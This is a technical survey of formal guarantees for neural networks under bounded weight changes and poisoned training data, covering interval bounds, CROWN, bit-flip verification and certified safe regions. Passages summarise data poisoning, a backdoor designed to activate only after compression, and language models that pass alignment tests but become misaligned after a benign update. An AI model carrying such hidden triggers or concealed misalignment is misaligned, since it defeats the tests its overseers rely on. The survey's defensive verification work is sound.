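# Formal guarantees for neural networks under bounded weight changes and poisoned training data

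## What a guarantee over weights or training data says

A neural network computes its output from an input and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Testing checks the network's outputs on some inputs, while formal verification proves that a property holds for every case in a set, including cases nobody has tested. Most formal verification work concerns trained networks with fixed weights.

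However, companies retrain networks on fresh data, and anyone who downloads a language model can train it further. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Safe Model Updates* that further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the person doing it means no harm, and that checking every new version from scratch is often impractical. Some researchers instead try to prove in advance that a network behaves acceptably for every setting of its weights in a given region. Others try to prove that training gives an acceptable result even if someone has tampered with a limited number of training examples.

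### Networks, updates and fine-tuning

We write f(x, θ) for the output of a network on input x with weights θ. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds some constants (which also count as weights), and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. A language model similarly outputs a score for every fragment of text that could come next.

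Training starts from some initial θ and repeats a small correction many times. In the plainest version, stochastic gradient descent, one update is

θ(new) = θ − (α / |B|) · Σ ∇L(f(x, θ), y)

B is a batch, a small group of training examples, and |B| is the number of examples in it. Each example is an input x with its correct answer y. The loss L measures how far the network's output is from that answer. The gradient ∇L has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The sum Σ runs over the batch, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step. So the update moves each weight in the direction that reduces the average loss on the batch.

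Fine-tuning is the same process started from a checkpoint, the saved weights of a trained model, and usually run on a smaller dataset. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the computing resources this takes. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only an add-on to selected weight tables, formed by multiplying two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an add-on of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. This restricts the form of the change but does not by itself limit its size.

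### Three statements with "for all"

The familiar certificate fixes the weights and covers many inputs:

∀x ∈ X : ψ(f(x, θ))

The symbol ∀ means "for all", X is a set of inputs, and ψ is the property that the output should have. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the most widely studied case is local robustness. In this case, X contains every input within a small distance ε of one correctly classified example, and ψ requires the network to give them all the correct class. A successful proof shows that no change to that example within distance ε can change the network's answer.

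A guarantee over weights moves the "for all" to the other argument of f:

∀θ′ ∈ R : S(θ′)

R is a region of possible weight settings, normally one that surrounds the current checkpoint θ, and θ′ is any setting in R. S(θ′) means that the network with weights θ′ meets the specification S, the precisely stated property being proved, such as accuracy above 90% on a given task. When the statement holds, R is a safe region. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call a safe region a "locally invariant domain" if it is in one piece and contains θ. They also note that a region containing only θ satisfies this definition whenever the original model meets S, but permits no change to the weights. A useful result therefore needs a larger region.

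*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that verifying a network over a range of weights θ involves a different kind of arithmetic from verifying it over a range of inputs x. With fixed weights, each layer multiplies unknown values by known constants, and for a network without any ReLU-like function the standard verification questions reduce to linear programs, which computers solve efficiently. When the weights are unknown too, each layer multiplies unknowns by unknowns. Deciding whether a box of weight settings contains one that produces a forbidden output is then as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It stays that hard if the box shrinks as the network grows, and even if the input is a single fixed value. Wurm's proof needs the network to use some weights in two places,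 as convolutional image networks do. The case where every weight is used in only one place and has its own limits is open. Exact tools built for fixed weights therefore cannot be extended to unknown weights just by adding the weights as variables.

A guarantee over training data goes back one step further, to where the weights come from:

∀D′ with d(D, D′) ≤ k : S(M(D′))

D is the training set and D′ is an altered version of it. The distance d(D, D′) is the number of examples in which the two differ. The poisoning budget k is the largest number of examples the adversary can alter. The training procedure M takes a dataset and returns the final weights, so M(D′) is the model trained on the altered data.

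M includes the initial weights, the order of the examples, the learning rate and the number of steps. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) proves statements of this form on the assumption that all of these stay fixed, so a certificate for one recipe does not cover another. "Alter" can mean shifting examples by a limited amount, removing them or substituting arbitrary new ones, and the paper's framework has a separate version for each. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) sets the budget k per batch, not for the whole dataset, so a budget of 5 covers up to 500 altered examples over a hundred batches.

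Nobody can prove such a statement by retraining on every D′, because there are more than 10²³ ways to choose which 10 of 1,000 examples to replace, even before counting the possible replacements.

### Sound, complete and vacuous

A method is sound if every claim it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every true claim. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) has a small example that can illustrate soundness. The network returns its input unchanged, f(x) = x, the input lies within 0.1 of 1, and the claim is that the output is at least 1. An input of 0.99 gives an output of 0.99, so the claim is false and a sound method never certifies it.

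To illustrate completeness, consider f(x) = 2x − x on the same inputs, with the claim that the output is at least 0.8. The claim is true, because the function equals x and x is at least 0.9. But a method that bounds the two terms separately puts 2x between 1.8 and 2.2 and x between 0.9 and 1.1, so it can only place the difference between 0.7 and 1.3, which is not enough to confirm the claim. *FAME* (2026), a paper on provable explanations of network decisions, calls this a "don't know" state, in which the property holds but the verifier cannot prove it. Most practical methods for weights and training data give up completeness to gain speed, so a failed proof is not evidence that anything is wrong with the model.

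A vacuous bound is true but too weak to be useful. For example, "This classifier gets at least 0% of its answers right" holds for every classifier. Sound methods tend towards vacuous bounds as their small overestimates accumulate. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, report this risk for deeper networks and longer training.

A verifier that is sound in theory can also give wrong results in practice. *SoundnessBench* (2024) warns that bugs can make a verifier unsound even when its theory is correct, and that these errors are hard to notice without a known counterexample. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits differences between the idealised, full-precision network that a verifier analyses and the network as it runs, and gets wrong results from every theoretically sound verifier its authors know of. A certificate therefore covers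 only a mathematical model of the network, and somebody still has to check that the deployed system matches it.

### When the reachable set fits inside the safe region

The guarantee over weights and the guarantee over data meet in the space of weight settings. Collect all the final weights that a training procedure could arrive at under the permitted changes to its data:

Reach(D, k) = { M(D′) : d(D, D′) ≤ k }

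The reachable set, Reach(D, k), contains every model that the procedure can produce from any dataset D′ the adversary could choose. If this set is contained in a safe region R, written Reach(D, k) ⊆ R, then the resulting model is safe whichever D′ the adversary chooses.

The exact reachable set can be computed only for the simplest models, so researchers compute a larger set V that is guaranteed to contain it. Sosnin and colleagues prove that the worst result over V is at least as bad as the worst result over all permitted datasets, so a specification that holds over V also holds over all permitted datasets. The complete argument is the chain Reach(D, k) ⊆ V ⊆ R.

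An invented example with a single weight shows how the chain works and how it can fail. Let f(x, θ) = θx, with a starting checkpoint of θ = 1. The training set has ten examples, each with input 1 and correct answer 1, and the loss is the squared error. An adversary may replace two of the ten answers with any numbers between 0 and 2. The specification is that the output for input 1 stays between 0.75 and 1.25, so the safe region is the same interval of weights. With all ten examples in every batch and a learning rate of 0.25, each update moves the weight halfway towards the average answer in the training set. The adversary can push that average down to 0.8 or up to 1.2. The weight therefore lies between 0.9 and 1.1 after one update and between 0.85 and 1.15 after two, and it stays between 0.8 and 1.2 however long training continues, so every reachable model is safe.

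A cruder method than this exact calculation keeps only a lower and an upper limit for the weight after each update, which is the idea behind interval propagation. The weight appears twice in the update formula, as the starting point and inside the gradient, and the cruder method lets it take its lowest value in one place and its highest in the other, which can't happen in a real training run. The limits are 0.9 and 1.1 after the first update, 0.75 and 1.25 after the second, and 0.525 and 1.475 after the third. At the third update V extends outside the safe region and the proof fails, though the training is exactly as harmless as before. By the tenth update the limits are roughly −10.3 and 12.3.

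A guarantee about the models fine-tuned from a given model would also require V to fit inside R, where the training procedure is the "limited fine-tuning" and the fine-tuner can choose any data. As Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker observe, two datasets of n examples can differ in at most n places, so a set V computed for a budget of k = n contains the outcome of training on any dataset of that size, but only for one training recipe. A guarantee covering everyone who might fine-tune a published model within stated limits would also have to cover every permitted learning rate, number of steps and order of examples, and all the resulting sets would have to fit inside R.

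A developer can enforce the inclusion instead of computing a reachable set. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues take new weights from any training method and move them back into the safe region if they fall outside it. Their definition of a safe update mechanism therefore covers every possible dataset, including hostile ones. The definition does not require the updated model to learn its new task, so a mechanism that never changes the weights satisfies it. Enforcement may be easier for a developer who controls the training. But someone who has downloaded the weights can skip this step, and then only a bound on the weights their training could reach would help.

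### One prediction, an average, or every input

So far, S in these formulas has stood for any specification. In practice it covers three quite different objects, and a certificate for one is easily mistaken for a certificate for another.

The narrowest guarantee covers a single prediction. Sosnin and colleagues distinguish a prediction certified stable, meaning that no permitted change to the training data alters it, from one certified correct, meaning that it is also right. To certify either, they bound every class score over all the weights in V and check that the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of each other class.

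A guarantee can also cover average performance on a task. Certified accuracy, for example, is a lower bound on the share of test examples that each reachable model gets right. The usual method certifies examples one at a time and counts the successes, which can underestimate the worst-case accuracy. Suppose a test set has two examples, and an adversary can make either prediction wrong but never both with the same altered dataset. Neither prediction can be certified alone, so the count gives 0%, while the true worst case is 50%. Certifying a whole set of examples at once gives a tighter bound but takes more computation.

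An average over a test set is also only an estimate of the average over the population that the test examples come from. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues correct for this with standard statistical inequalities. With 1,000 test examples and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality lowers a certified accuracy by about 3.9 percentage points, provided nobody used those examples to choose the region. The guarantee then holds with high probability rather than certainty, and only for that population. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which certifies language models that judge the safety of text, explains that the population may include jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), but that the certificate does not cover a change in the population itself.

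The broadest guarantees cover a model's behaviour on every input in a stated set. Wurm writes a guarantee over both weights and inputs as "for all θ in W, for all x in A", where W is a set of weight settings and A a set of inputs, and requires the output always to land in an acceptable set. Certificates against backdoors cover less than this but more than average behaviour. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, planted through the training data, that changes the model's behaviour whenever it appears in an input, so the proof has to cover each test example and every version of it that a trigger could create.

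For a language model, a guarantee about average performance is much weaker than a guarantee about every request in a set. A model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests on average may still comply with every request of some rare type, as long as that type makes up no more than 1% of the population. Even a tight certificate of average performance can't rule this out. That requires a proof covering every request in a set, and someone has to be able to define the set.

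## Bounding a network's output over a box of weights

A weight box gives every weight its own lower and upper limit. Even one uncertain weight can take infinitely many values, so a verifier can't check them one by one and has to bound the network's output for all of them at once. Interval propagation takes the least computation, but its limits grew too wide in the one-weight training example.

### Interval propagation

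Each layer computes ReLU(Wh + b) from the previous layer's outputs h. Suppose a weight lies in [w₁, w₂] and the value it multiplies lies in [h₁, h₂]. Their product is smallest and largest at endpoints of these intervals, so the verifier computes w₁h₁, w₁h₂, w₂h₁ and w₂h₂ and keeps the smallest and the largest. For each neuron, it adds the smallest products along the corresponding row of W to the lower limit of the bias, which gives a lower limit on the neuron's value before ReLU. The largest products and the upper limit of the bias give an upper limit. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so applying it to both limits gives limits on the neuron's output. The verifier then repeats the calculation for the next layer, using these limits as the ranges for h.

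Checking four corners for every weight is slow on hardware built for matrix products. An algorithm by Siegfried Rump instead describes each interval by its centre and radius. If the weights have centres C and radii R, and the incoming values have centres c and radii r, then every possible product lies within |C|r + R(|c| + r) of Cc, and ordinary matrix products can compute all of these terms. According to Sosnin and colleagues, this takes no more than four times the computation of a normal matrix product, so bounding a network over a box of weights takes about as much computation as running it four times. The resulting intervals can be slightly wider than those from checking corners. For a weight in [0.8, 1.2] and a value in [1.6, 2.4], the corners give [1.28, 2.88], while centres and radii give [1.12, 2.88].

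Treating related quantities as unrelated causes a much larger loss, as in the 2x − x example. Take a hidden value h = w·x, with x = 1 and w anywhere in [0.8, 1.2], that feeds two outputs, 2h and 1.5h. The first output is always larger, by 0.5h, which is at least 0.4. But interval propagation places the first output in [1.6, 2.4] and the second in [1.2, 1.8]. The proof fails because these ranges overlap. It compares the lowest first output, which needs w = 0.8, with the highest second output, which needs w = 1.2.

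In the same example, this shrinks the certified radius. Suppose w ranges over [1 − ε, 1 + ε]. Separate intervals prove that the first output is larger only when 2(1 − ε) > 1.5(1 + ε), or ε < 1/7. But the first output is larger for every positive w, so the true radius is 1. The certified radius is therefore one seventh of the true one, in a network with one uncertain weight.

In a fully connected network with a fixed input and separate limits on each weight, this kind of loss develops gradually. The first layer's limits are exact because each neuron has its own weights. In the second layer, the limits on each individual neuron are still exact, and the intervals lose only the relation between neurons. From the third layer on, each neuron combines values that depend on the same earlier ones, so even its own limits become too wide.

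### Carrying formulas instead of numbers

CROWN, a 2018 method first developed for uncertain inputs, recovers some of these relations. It rewrites the quantity to be bounded, such as the first output minus the second, as a linear formula in the values of the last hidden layer, then in those of the layer before, and so on back to the input. In the example, the difference is (2 − 1.5)h, which becomes 0.5·w·x. CROWN puts in the limits on w only after this step, which gives [0.4, 0.6] and proves the claim.

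ReLU is not linear, so CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. If the input z to a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, for instance, the output is at most 0.75(z + 1), a line that meets the ReLU curve at both ends of that interval, and at least az for any slope a between 0 and 1. For an upper bound on the whole formula, CROWN uses the upper line where the neuron has a positive coefficient and the lower line where the coefficient is negative.

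Sosnin and colleagues extended CROWN to networks whose weights are themselves intervals, which they needed to bound gradients during training. The coefficients in the formula then become intervals too. Suppose the two output weights in the example are also uncertain, one in [1.9, 2.1] and the other in [1.4, 1.6]. The coefficient of h then lies in [0.3, 0.7], the difference is at least 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the proof still works. But if the interval for a coefficient includes zero, its sign is unknown, so the method cannot determine which line to use. It then uses a constant limit for the neuron and loses the neuron's relation to the others. Wider boxes make this more common, so the advantage of CROWN shrinks as the permitted weight changes grow.

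CROWN with interval weights can even give looser bounds than plain interval propagation, because the product of several interval matrices depends on which pair is multiplied first. Interval propagation multiplies forwards from the input, and CROWN multiplies backwards from the output. Suppose a neuron computes x₁ − x₂, with both inputs equal to 1, and its value is then multiplied by a weight between 0.5 and 1.5. Working forwards, the neuron's value is exactly 0, so the output is 0. Working backwards, x₁ gets a coefficient in [0.5, 1.5] and x₂ gets one in [−1.5, −0.5]. CROWN then bounds the two terms separately, even though both coefficients come from the same weight, and returns [−1, 1].

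In tests on household electricity data, Sosnin and colleagues found that CROWN gave tighter bounds for deeper networks, while plain interval propagation could be tighter for shallow, wide ones. They therefore compute both and keep whichever bound is tighter in each place. CROWN also requires much more computation. For m layers of n neurons, the computation per example grows as mn² for interval propagation and as m²n³ for CROWN. Ignoring constant factors, CROWN therefore takes 10,000 times as much computation for a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons.

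### The first certified radii

*Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses linear relaxation to find how far weights can move before a network might change its answer. The method takes one correctly classified image and one layer, and looks for the largest ε such that every weight in that layer can move by up to ε without changing the predicted class.

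The problem is simpler when only one layer changes, because the earlier layers still pass exact values z into it. Each neuron in the changed layer can then shift by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values in z. The method bounds each ReLU with straight lines to carry this uncertainty to the output. The limits on the output widen steadily as ε grows, so a binary search can find the largest ε that passes. The method bounds each class separately before comparing them, so on the example with outputs 2h and 1.5h it also stops at 1/7.

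When several layers change at once, uncertain weights multiply uncertain values, and Weng and colleagues fall back on interval propagation for that part.

The experiments used fully connected networks of 2 to 10 layers on small image datasets such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They also included a "fault sneaking" attack on a 10-layer network. This attack edits weights so that chosen images get the wrong class while other images keep theirs. The table compares the certified radius with the largest change the attack made to any weight.

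| Layer changed | MNIST, certified | MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 0.0007 | 0.056 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 0.000004 | 0.036 |

On MNIST, each extra layer between the weight change and the output cuts the certified radius by a factor of 11 to 28. From layer 10 to layer 7, the radius falls about 4,000-fold, while the attack's changes shrink by less than half. Weng and colleagues take both declines as a sign that earlier layers really are more vulnerable. They also say that the linear bounds get looser with each layer, which seems to account for most of the fall in the radius. The comparison is rough because the attack had to alter the predictions for certain images and preserve others, rather than find the smallest change that flips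 one image.

Weng and colleagues also used the certified radii to guide quantisation, which saves memory by rounding weights to a few bits and so changes them slightly. They limited the rounding in each layer to a typical certified radius, usually the median over 100 training images, and the accuracy of an 8-layer network on photographs of house numbers rose by around 10%. This does not certify the rounded network, because a limit set at the median is larger than the certified radius for about half of those images.

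### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, give a formula that makes the effect of depth easy to see. It concerns the margin, the gap between the scores of two classes. If every weight in one layer before the last moves by at most ε, the margin between classes i and j changes by at most

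ε · ‖z‖₁ · (‖W‖ for each layer in between, multiplied together) · ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖₁

‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the inputs to the changed layer. For each layer between the changed one and the last, ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one neuron. The final factor is the sum of the absolute differences between the last layer's weights for class i and class j.

Because that last factor uses the difference between the two sets of weights, the formula gives the exact answer for the earlier example. The margin is 0.5 and can change by at most 0.5ε, so the formula certifies every ε below 1. The product in the middle makes the bound loose. Suppose each neuron has 100 incoming weights, each either 0.1 or −0.1. Their absolute values add up to 10, so the bound grows tenfold at every layer and 100,000-fold over five layers. Errors with unrelated signs would mostly cancel,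 and their typical size would hardly grow. A sound bound can't assume this cancellation, so it has to allow for the worst case at every neuron, even though usually no single setting of the weights produces the worst case at all of them together.

CROWN tracks some of this cancellation, but it adds a little error at every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. As the limits widen, more ReLUs have such inputs. Sosnin and colleagues report that both kinds of bound tend to weaken exponentially with depth.

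If all the layers change at once, Tsai and colleagues' formula has one such error term per layer. The values entering each layer also become larger, because they account for changes in earlier layers.

Tsai and colleagues then trained networks to keep these bounds small by adding the worst-case margin error and the sizes of the weight matrices to the training loss. Their main test used an MNIST network with layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 neurons, or about 111,000 weights. They attacked it by moving all the weights, step by step within a box, in the direction that raised the loss. The area under the curve of accuracy against box size was about twice as large for the best network as for one trained normally. These figures measure accuracy under one attack. A stronger attack might lower it further, so they are not certified accuracies.

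### Boxes that hold a share of the probability

In 2020 Matthew Wicker and others applied weight boxes to Bayesian neural networks. Such a network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting, and each prediction draws on that distribution. If a verifier proves that a box of weights is safe, the probability of drawing a safe network is at least the probability of the box. Adding the probabilities of several safe boxes that don't overlap gives a better lower bound. Sosnin and colleagues call this the work most closely related to theirs because it uses intervals for the inputs and the weights together.

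A certificate of this kind can leave out unlikely weight settings, which an ordinary weight box cannot. But when there are many weights, a box has to be wide to hold most of the probability. Suppose the weights are independent and normally distributed. A box that extends two standard deviations either side of the mean holds 95% of the probability for one weight, but less than 1% for 100 weights together. To hold 99% for 1,000 weights, the box has to extend about 4.4 standard deviations each way, and the verifier has to prove that this much larger box is safe.

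The guarantee is also only as relevant as the distribution, because it gives the probability that a random draw from that distribution is safe. That probability may not apply when someone fine-tunes a model on data they chose, since the resulting weights are not a random draw.

### Bit flips in stored weights

An attacker who repeatedly accesses one row of a computer's memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows. If those rows hold a neural network's weights, a single flip can change the network's behaviour. In a network with 8-bit weights, for example, flipping the sign bit turns a weight of 85 into −43.

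*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, which checks whether a network gives the right class for every input in a region, whichever weight the attacker alters. Verifying each damaged network separately would mean checking 800,000 networks to cover every single bit flip in a network with 100,000 8-bit weights, and about 320 billion to cover every way of flipping one bit in each of two weights.

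BFAVerifier instead replaces one weight at a time with an interval that covers every value the flips could give it, then bounds the output by linear relaxation. Where an uncertain weight w multiplies the output of a ReLU, it encloses the product w·ReLU(z) between lines directly, which is tighter than enclosing the ReLU first and then multiplying by w.

The interval can still include many values that a bit flip cannot produce. Flipping one bit of a weight of 85 can give eight other values, ranging from −43 to 117, but the interval between those two contains 161 whole numbers. The tool can therefore split the interval, treating −43 separately and bounding the other seven values between 21 and 117.

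If some weights remain unproven, BFAVerifier encodes the question as a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and passes it to an exact solver. This makes the tool complete as well as sound. Exact verification is possible here because a flipped weight can take only a few values. Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, the same level of difficulty as finding a bad input for a fixed ReLU network.

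The tests covered networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, weights of 4 to 8 bits and attacks that flipped 1 to 4 bits. The networks classified MNIST digits or gave collision-avoidance advice for aircraft. The method was up to 30 times faster than checking each altered network in turn with a similar relaxation, and it proved most of the original networks in the benchmark safe from the attacks.

By default, the attacker can alter only one weight. This is realistic for memory faults, because existing attack tools can typically induce only one bit flip. Fine-tuning usually changes a great many weights by a small amount each, and a guarantee that holds when any one weight changes drastically does not cover such changes.

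### Why exact answers are harder over weights

With a continuous range for every weight, the exact method behind BFAVerifier no longer applies. Wurm distinguishes two questions about a box W of weights, a set A of inputs and a set B of outputs:

Wurm proves that the fault question is as hard as solving a general polynomial system. Formally, it is complete for the existential theory of the reals, meaning it is among the hardest problems that an efficient procedure can translate into such a system. This class contains every problem in NP, and most researchers believe it also contains harder ones.

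The result holds even if every node outputs its weighted sum unchanged, and the box can be very narrow. For a network with P weights, the permitted change to each can be as small as 1/Pᶜ, for any constant c chosen in advance. With c = 2 and 1,000 weights, that is one millionth. For ReLU networks, Wurm proves that the safety question is complete for the complementary class, which covers statements about all real numbers, even when safety only means that one output stays above zero.

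A small example shows how weights can encode polynomials. When the input is fixed at 1 and passes through two weights, a and b, two nodes carry the values a and b. The requirement a + a = b is linear. A third weight q, used twice, can enforce a·b = 1. Applied to the input, it produces q, which must equal b. Applied to the node carrying a, it produces q·a, which must equal 1. The only positive solution to both requirements is a = 1/√2 and b = √2. These numbers are irrational, but any linear program with rational coefficients that has a solution also has a rational one. So no such program can describe this network exactly, however narrow the intervals around a and b. Wurm's proof combines many constraints of these two kinds.

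Wurm also shows that the problem cannot be reformulated as a mixed-integer linear program of manageable size unless the existential theory of the reals is no harder than NP. The remaining options are methods for polynomials, such as splitting the weight intervals and bounding the output over each piece.

The hardness result is worst-case. If the usual beliefs about these complexity classes are right, no efficient exact method works on every network, but the proof uses specially constructed networks, and a trained network may be easier. The result also doesn't slow down sound methods that may answer "don't know", such as interval propagation. The hard safety cases depend on whether an output can reach exactly zero, which leaves open how hard the problem is for a verifier that can ignore tiny margins. The theorem concerns the difficulty of finding the safe region and doesn't imply that the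 region is small.

### The smallest change that alters an output

When a certified radius is tiny, either the bound is loose or the network is that sensitive. A known harmful change helps distinguish these cases, because no sound certificate can cover a box that contains it. Evans and Tanner (2026) derive such changes from a formula, without a search, in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*.

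Take one input and one layer with weights W, which receives the values z. Suppose the network would give a chosen wrong output if this layer's result Wz moved by d. The weight change ΔW therefore has to satisfy ΔW·z = d. Many changes do, and the smallest of them is

ΔW = d·zᵀ / ‖z‖²

Its size is ‖d‖ / ‖z‖ when measured as the square root of the sum of squares. For a box, size is instead the largest change to any single weight, and the minimum is the largest entry of d divided by the sum of the absolute values in z. In the example with outputs 2h and 1.5h, z is the input 1, and the two outputs tie when h falls by 1. The certified radius can therefore be at most 1, which is the true value, while separate intervals certified only 1/7.

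The formula requires the later layers to be invertible near the current values, so that d can be computed from the chosen output. For layers such as ReLU, which lose information, Evans and Tanner choose one of the possible inverses, and the result is still a valid upper bound on the certified radius. The bound also holds when other layers may change, since changing only one layer is still allowed. The formula gives the smallest change that produces one particular wrong output, but a different wrong output might need a smaller change, so the exact certified radius may be below the bound.

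One test of the formula used a 5-layer network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. For one point, the calculated weight changes ranged from 0.421 in the first layer to about 0.104 in the fourth and fifth. When each layer was then trained separately to flip the point's class with as small a change as possible, the smallest successful changes were 0.110 in the fourth layer and 0.112 in the fifth, just above the calculated values.

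Evans and Tanner also give a lower bound on the weight change needed to alter the predicted class, which works for any architecture and for changes in several layers. If the class scores change by at most L times the size of the weight change, then a change smaller than margin/(√2·L) can't alter the prediction. For one image and ResNet18, a standard image classifier, the margin was 2.55 and they estimated L at about 564, so the bound is about 0.003. When they pruned the network by setting some of its weights to zero, the class changed once the weights had moved by 0.091, roughly 29 times the bound. Pruning moves the weights in only one direction, and a much smaller change in a worse direction might alter the class.

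Evans and Tanner call the resulting pruning threshold provable under their assumptions, but their estimate of L may be too low. They measure how sensitive the scores are at one setting of the weights, and the sensitivity could be higher elsewhere in the region. A proof requires an upper bound that holds across the whole region.

An attacker can deliberately give a network a small safe region. Evans and Tanner trained image classifiers to behave normally until someone compresses them. In one CIFAR-10 network, the hidden trigger produced the attacker's chosen class for 10.1% of images, about the rate expected by chance with ten classes. After they mildly compressed the network by reducing the rank of the last layer's weight matrix from 10 to 8, the trigger worked on 96.2%. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed, so ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the problem. No sound method could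 certify a region around the original weights that included the compressed version.

For the language model Phi-2, Evans and Tanner replace the exact reversal with a linear approximation around the current weights. The approximation suggests that weight matrices could be compressed from rank 2,560 to about 1,900 without changing the outputs on the examples they tried, while the bound based on L allows compression only to about 2,100. They describe the approximation as a tool for sensitivity analysis, not a formal certificate.

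## Finding a safe region of weights and keeping updates inside it

The methods above check a given box. A developer who plans to keep training a model has to find a box that is provably safe but leaves as much room as possible for updates not yet planned.

Testing a model at its current weights doesn't establish how it behaves at nearby weights. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) show that language models can pass all standard black-box alignment tests, which use only inputs and outputs, and still become severely misaligned after a single benign update. They conclude that certification must examine the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after the update.

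### Searching for the largest box

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues treat the choice of region as an optimisation problem, in which they look for the largest safe region. They score behaviour with a function φ(θ, x, y) that is lower for better behaviour. A region T is safe if the population average of φ is at most a chosen level δ for every model in T. In their experiments, φ is one minus the accuracy, so with δ = 0.1 every model in a safe region is right at least 90% of the time.

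The full set of safe weights can have any shape, so nobody can solve this problem exactly. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues simplify it by considering only boxes, replacing the population average with an average over N examples, and using interval propagation to bound φ over the box. Boxes and interval propagation can only make the region smaller than it could have been, but the finite sample can make the certificate wrong, so the certificate needs a statistical correction.

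A made-up network with two weights illustrates the goal of the search. The network computes a·b·x, its current weights are a = b = 1, and the specification requires the output for x = 1 to stay between 0.5 and 1.5. If both weights range from about 0.71 to 1.22, the output ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, so these weight ranges form a safe box, and no other safe box has a larger area.

For a real network, the search adjusts the limits of the box to increase

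L = |T| + λ · (δ − upper bound on the average φ over T)

|T| is the size of the box, and the multiplier λ is a price for breaking the specification. The search alternates between two steps. In one, it moves the limits of the box in the direction that raises L. In the other, it raises λ if the bound is above δ and lowers it, though never below zero, if there is room to spare. A box that has grown too large therefore faces a rising price until it shrinks. (The update rules printed in the paper have the opposite signs, which fit the negative of this formula.) An extra step keeps the current weights inside the box.

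The search uses the gradient of "soft accuracy", which is the average probability that the network gives to the correct class. The gradient of true accuracy is usually zero, because a tiny change to the box usually leaves the number of correct answers unchanged. The search can stop at a box that slightly breaks the specification, so a final check computes a lower bound on the true accuracy over the finished box, and only this check produces the certificate.

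### Moving an update back into the box

A simple step called projection keeps updates inside the box. If an update moves a weight past its upper or lower limit, the developer sets the weight to that limit. In the two-weight example, suppose training proposes a = 1.4 and b = 0.9. Projection reduces a to its upper limit of 1.22 and leaves b unchanged.

The guarantee holds whatever data or algorithm produced the update, provided the developer projects the updated weights into the safe region. The developer can do this once at the end of training or after every step. Projecting after every step lets training adapt to the limits.

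For a series of tasks, the developer computes a box for each task and keeps later weights inside all of them. The overlap of these boxes is also a box. For each weight, its lower limit is the highest of the boxes' lower limits, and its upper limit is the lowest of their upper limits. The overlap can shrink but not grow as tasks are added. If the developer has kept some examples from earlier tasks, they can instead search for a new box around the latest weights that meets a separate requirement for each task.

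### What a finite sample can certify

The correction comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If the N examples are independent random draws, then with probability at least 1 − β the population accuracy is lower than the sample accuracy by no more than

√( ln(1/β) / 2N )

With 1,000 held-out examples and 99% confidence, the guarantee for the population is √(4.605 / 2,000), or about 4.8 percentage points, below the figure certified on those examples. A box certified at 90% on the examples therefore has a guarantee of 85.2% on the population. Reducing the gap to one point would take about 23,000 examples.

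A box contains infinitely many models, and a correction for one model doesn't automatically cover the others. One correction can cover them all if the developer applies it to the share of certified examples, meaning those that every model in the box provably gets right. For a fixed box, each random example is either certified or not, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to this share. No model in the box can be less accurate than the share, so the correction covers even a model that somebody chooses after looking at the test examples.

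But the box itself must not depend on those examples. Suppose a classifier has a weight for each word, and some word never appears in the sample. The search can then widen the interval for that word's weight while the certificate on the sample stays perfect, and the box will include models that fail whenever the word appears. The correction does not account for these failures.

So the examples must be kept out of the search for the box as well as out of training. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for a held-out set, but their pseudocode passes the same dataset to the training step and to the search. A certificate obtained this way is valid for those examples, but subtracting 4.8 points doesn't make it valid for the population. The remedy is a second held-out set used only for the final check.

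Choosing among several boxes also weakens the guarantee. In the language-model experiments, the search ran for 700 steps and saved a box every 20, producing 35 boxes. If a developer checks all 35 on the same fresh examples and then picks one, each certificate needs a stricter confidence level so that all of them hold together. With 1,000 examples, this increases the margin for sampling error from 4.8 to about 6.4 points.

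The same reasoning doesn't help with a box fitted to the examples, because it would have to cover every box the search could have returned. With 1,000 weights and 32 bits for each lower and upper limit, there are 2⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible boxes, and the correction is about 470 percentage points, which makes the bound vacuous.

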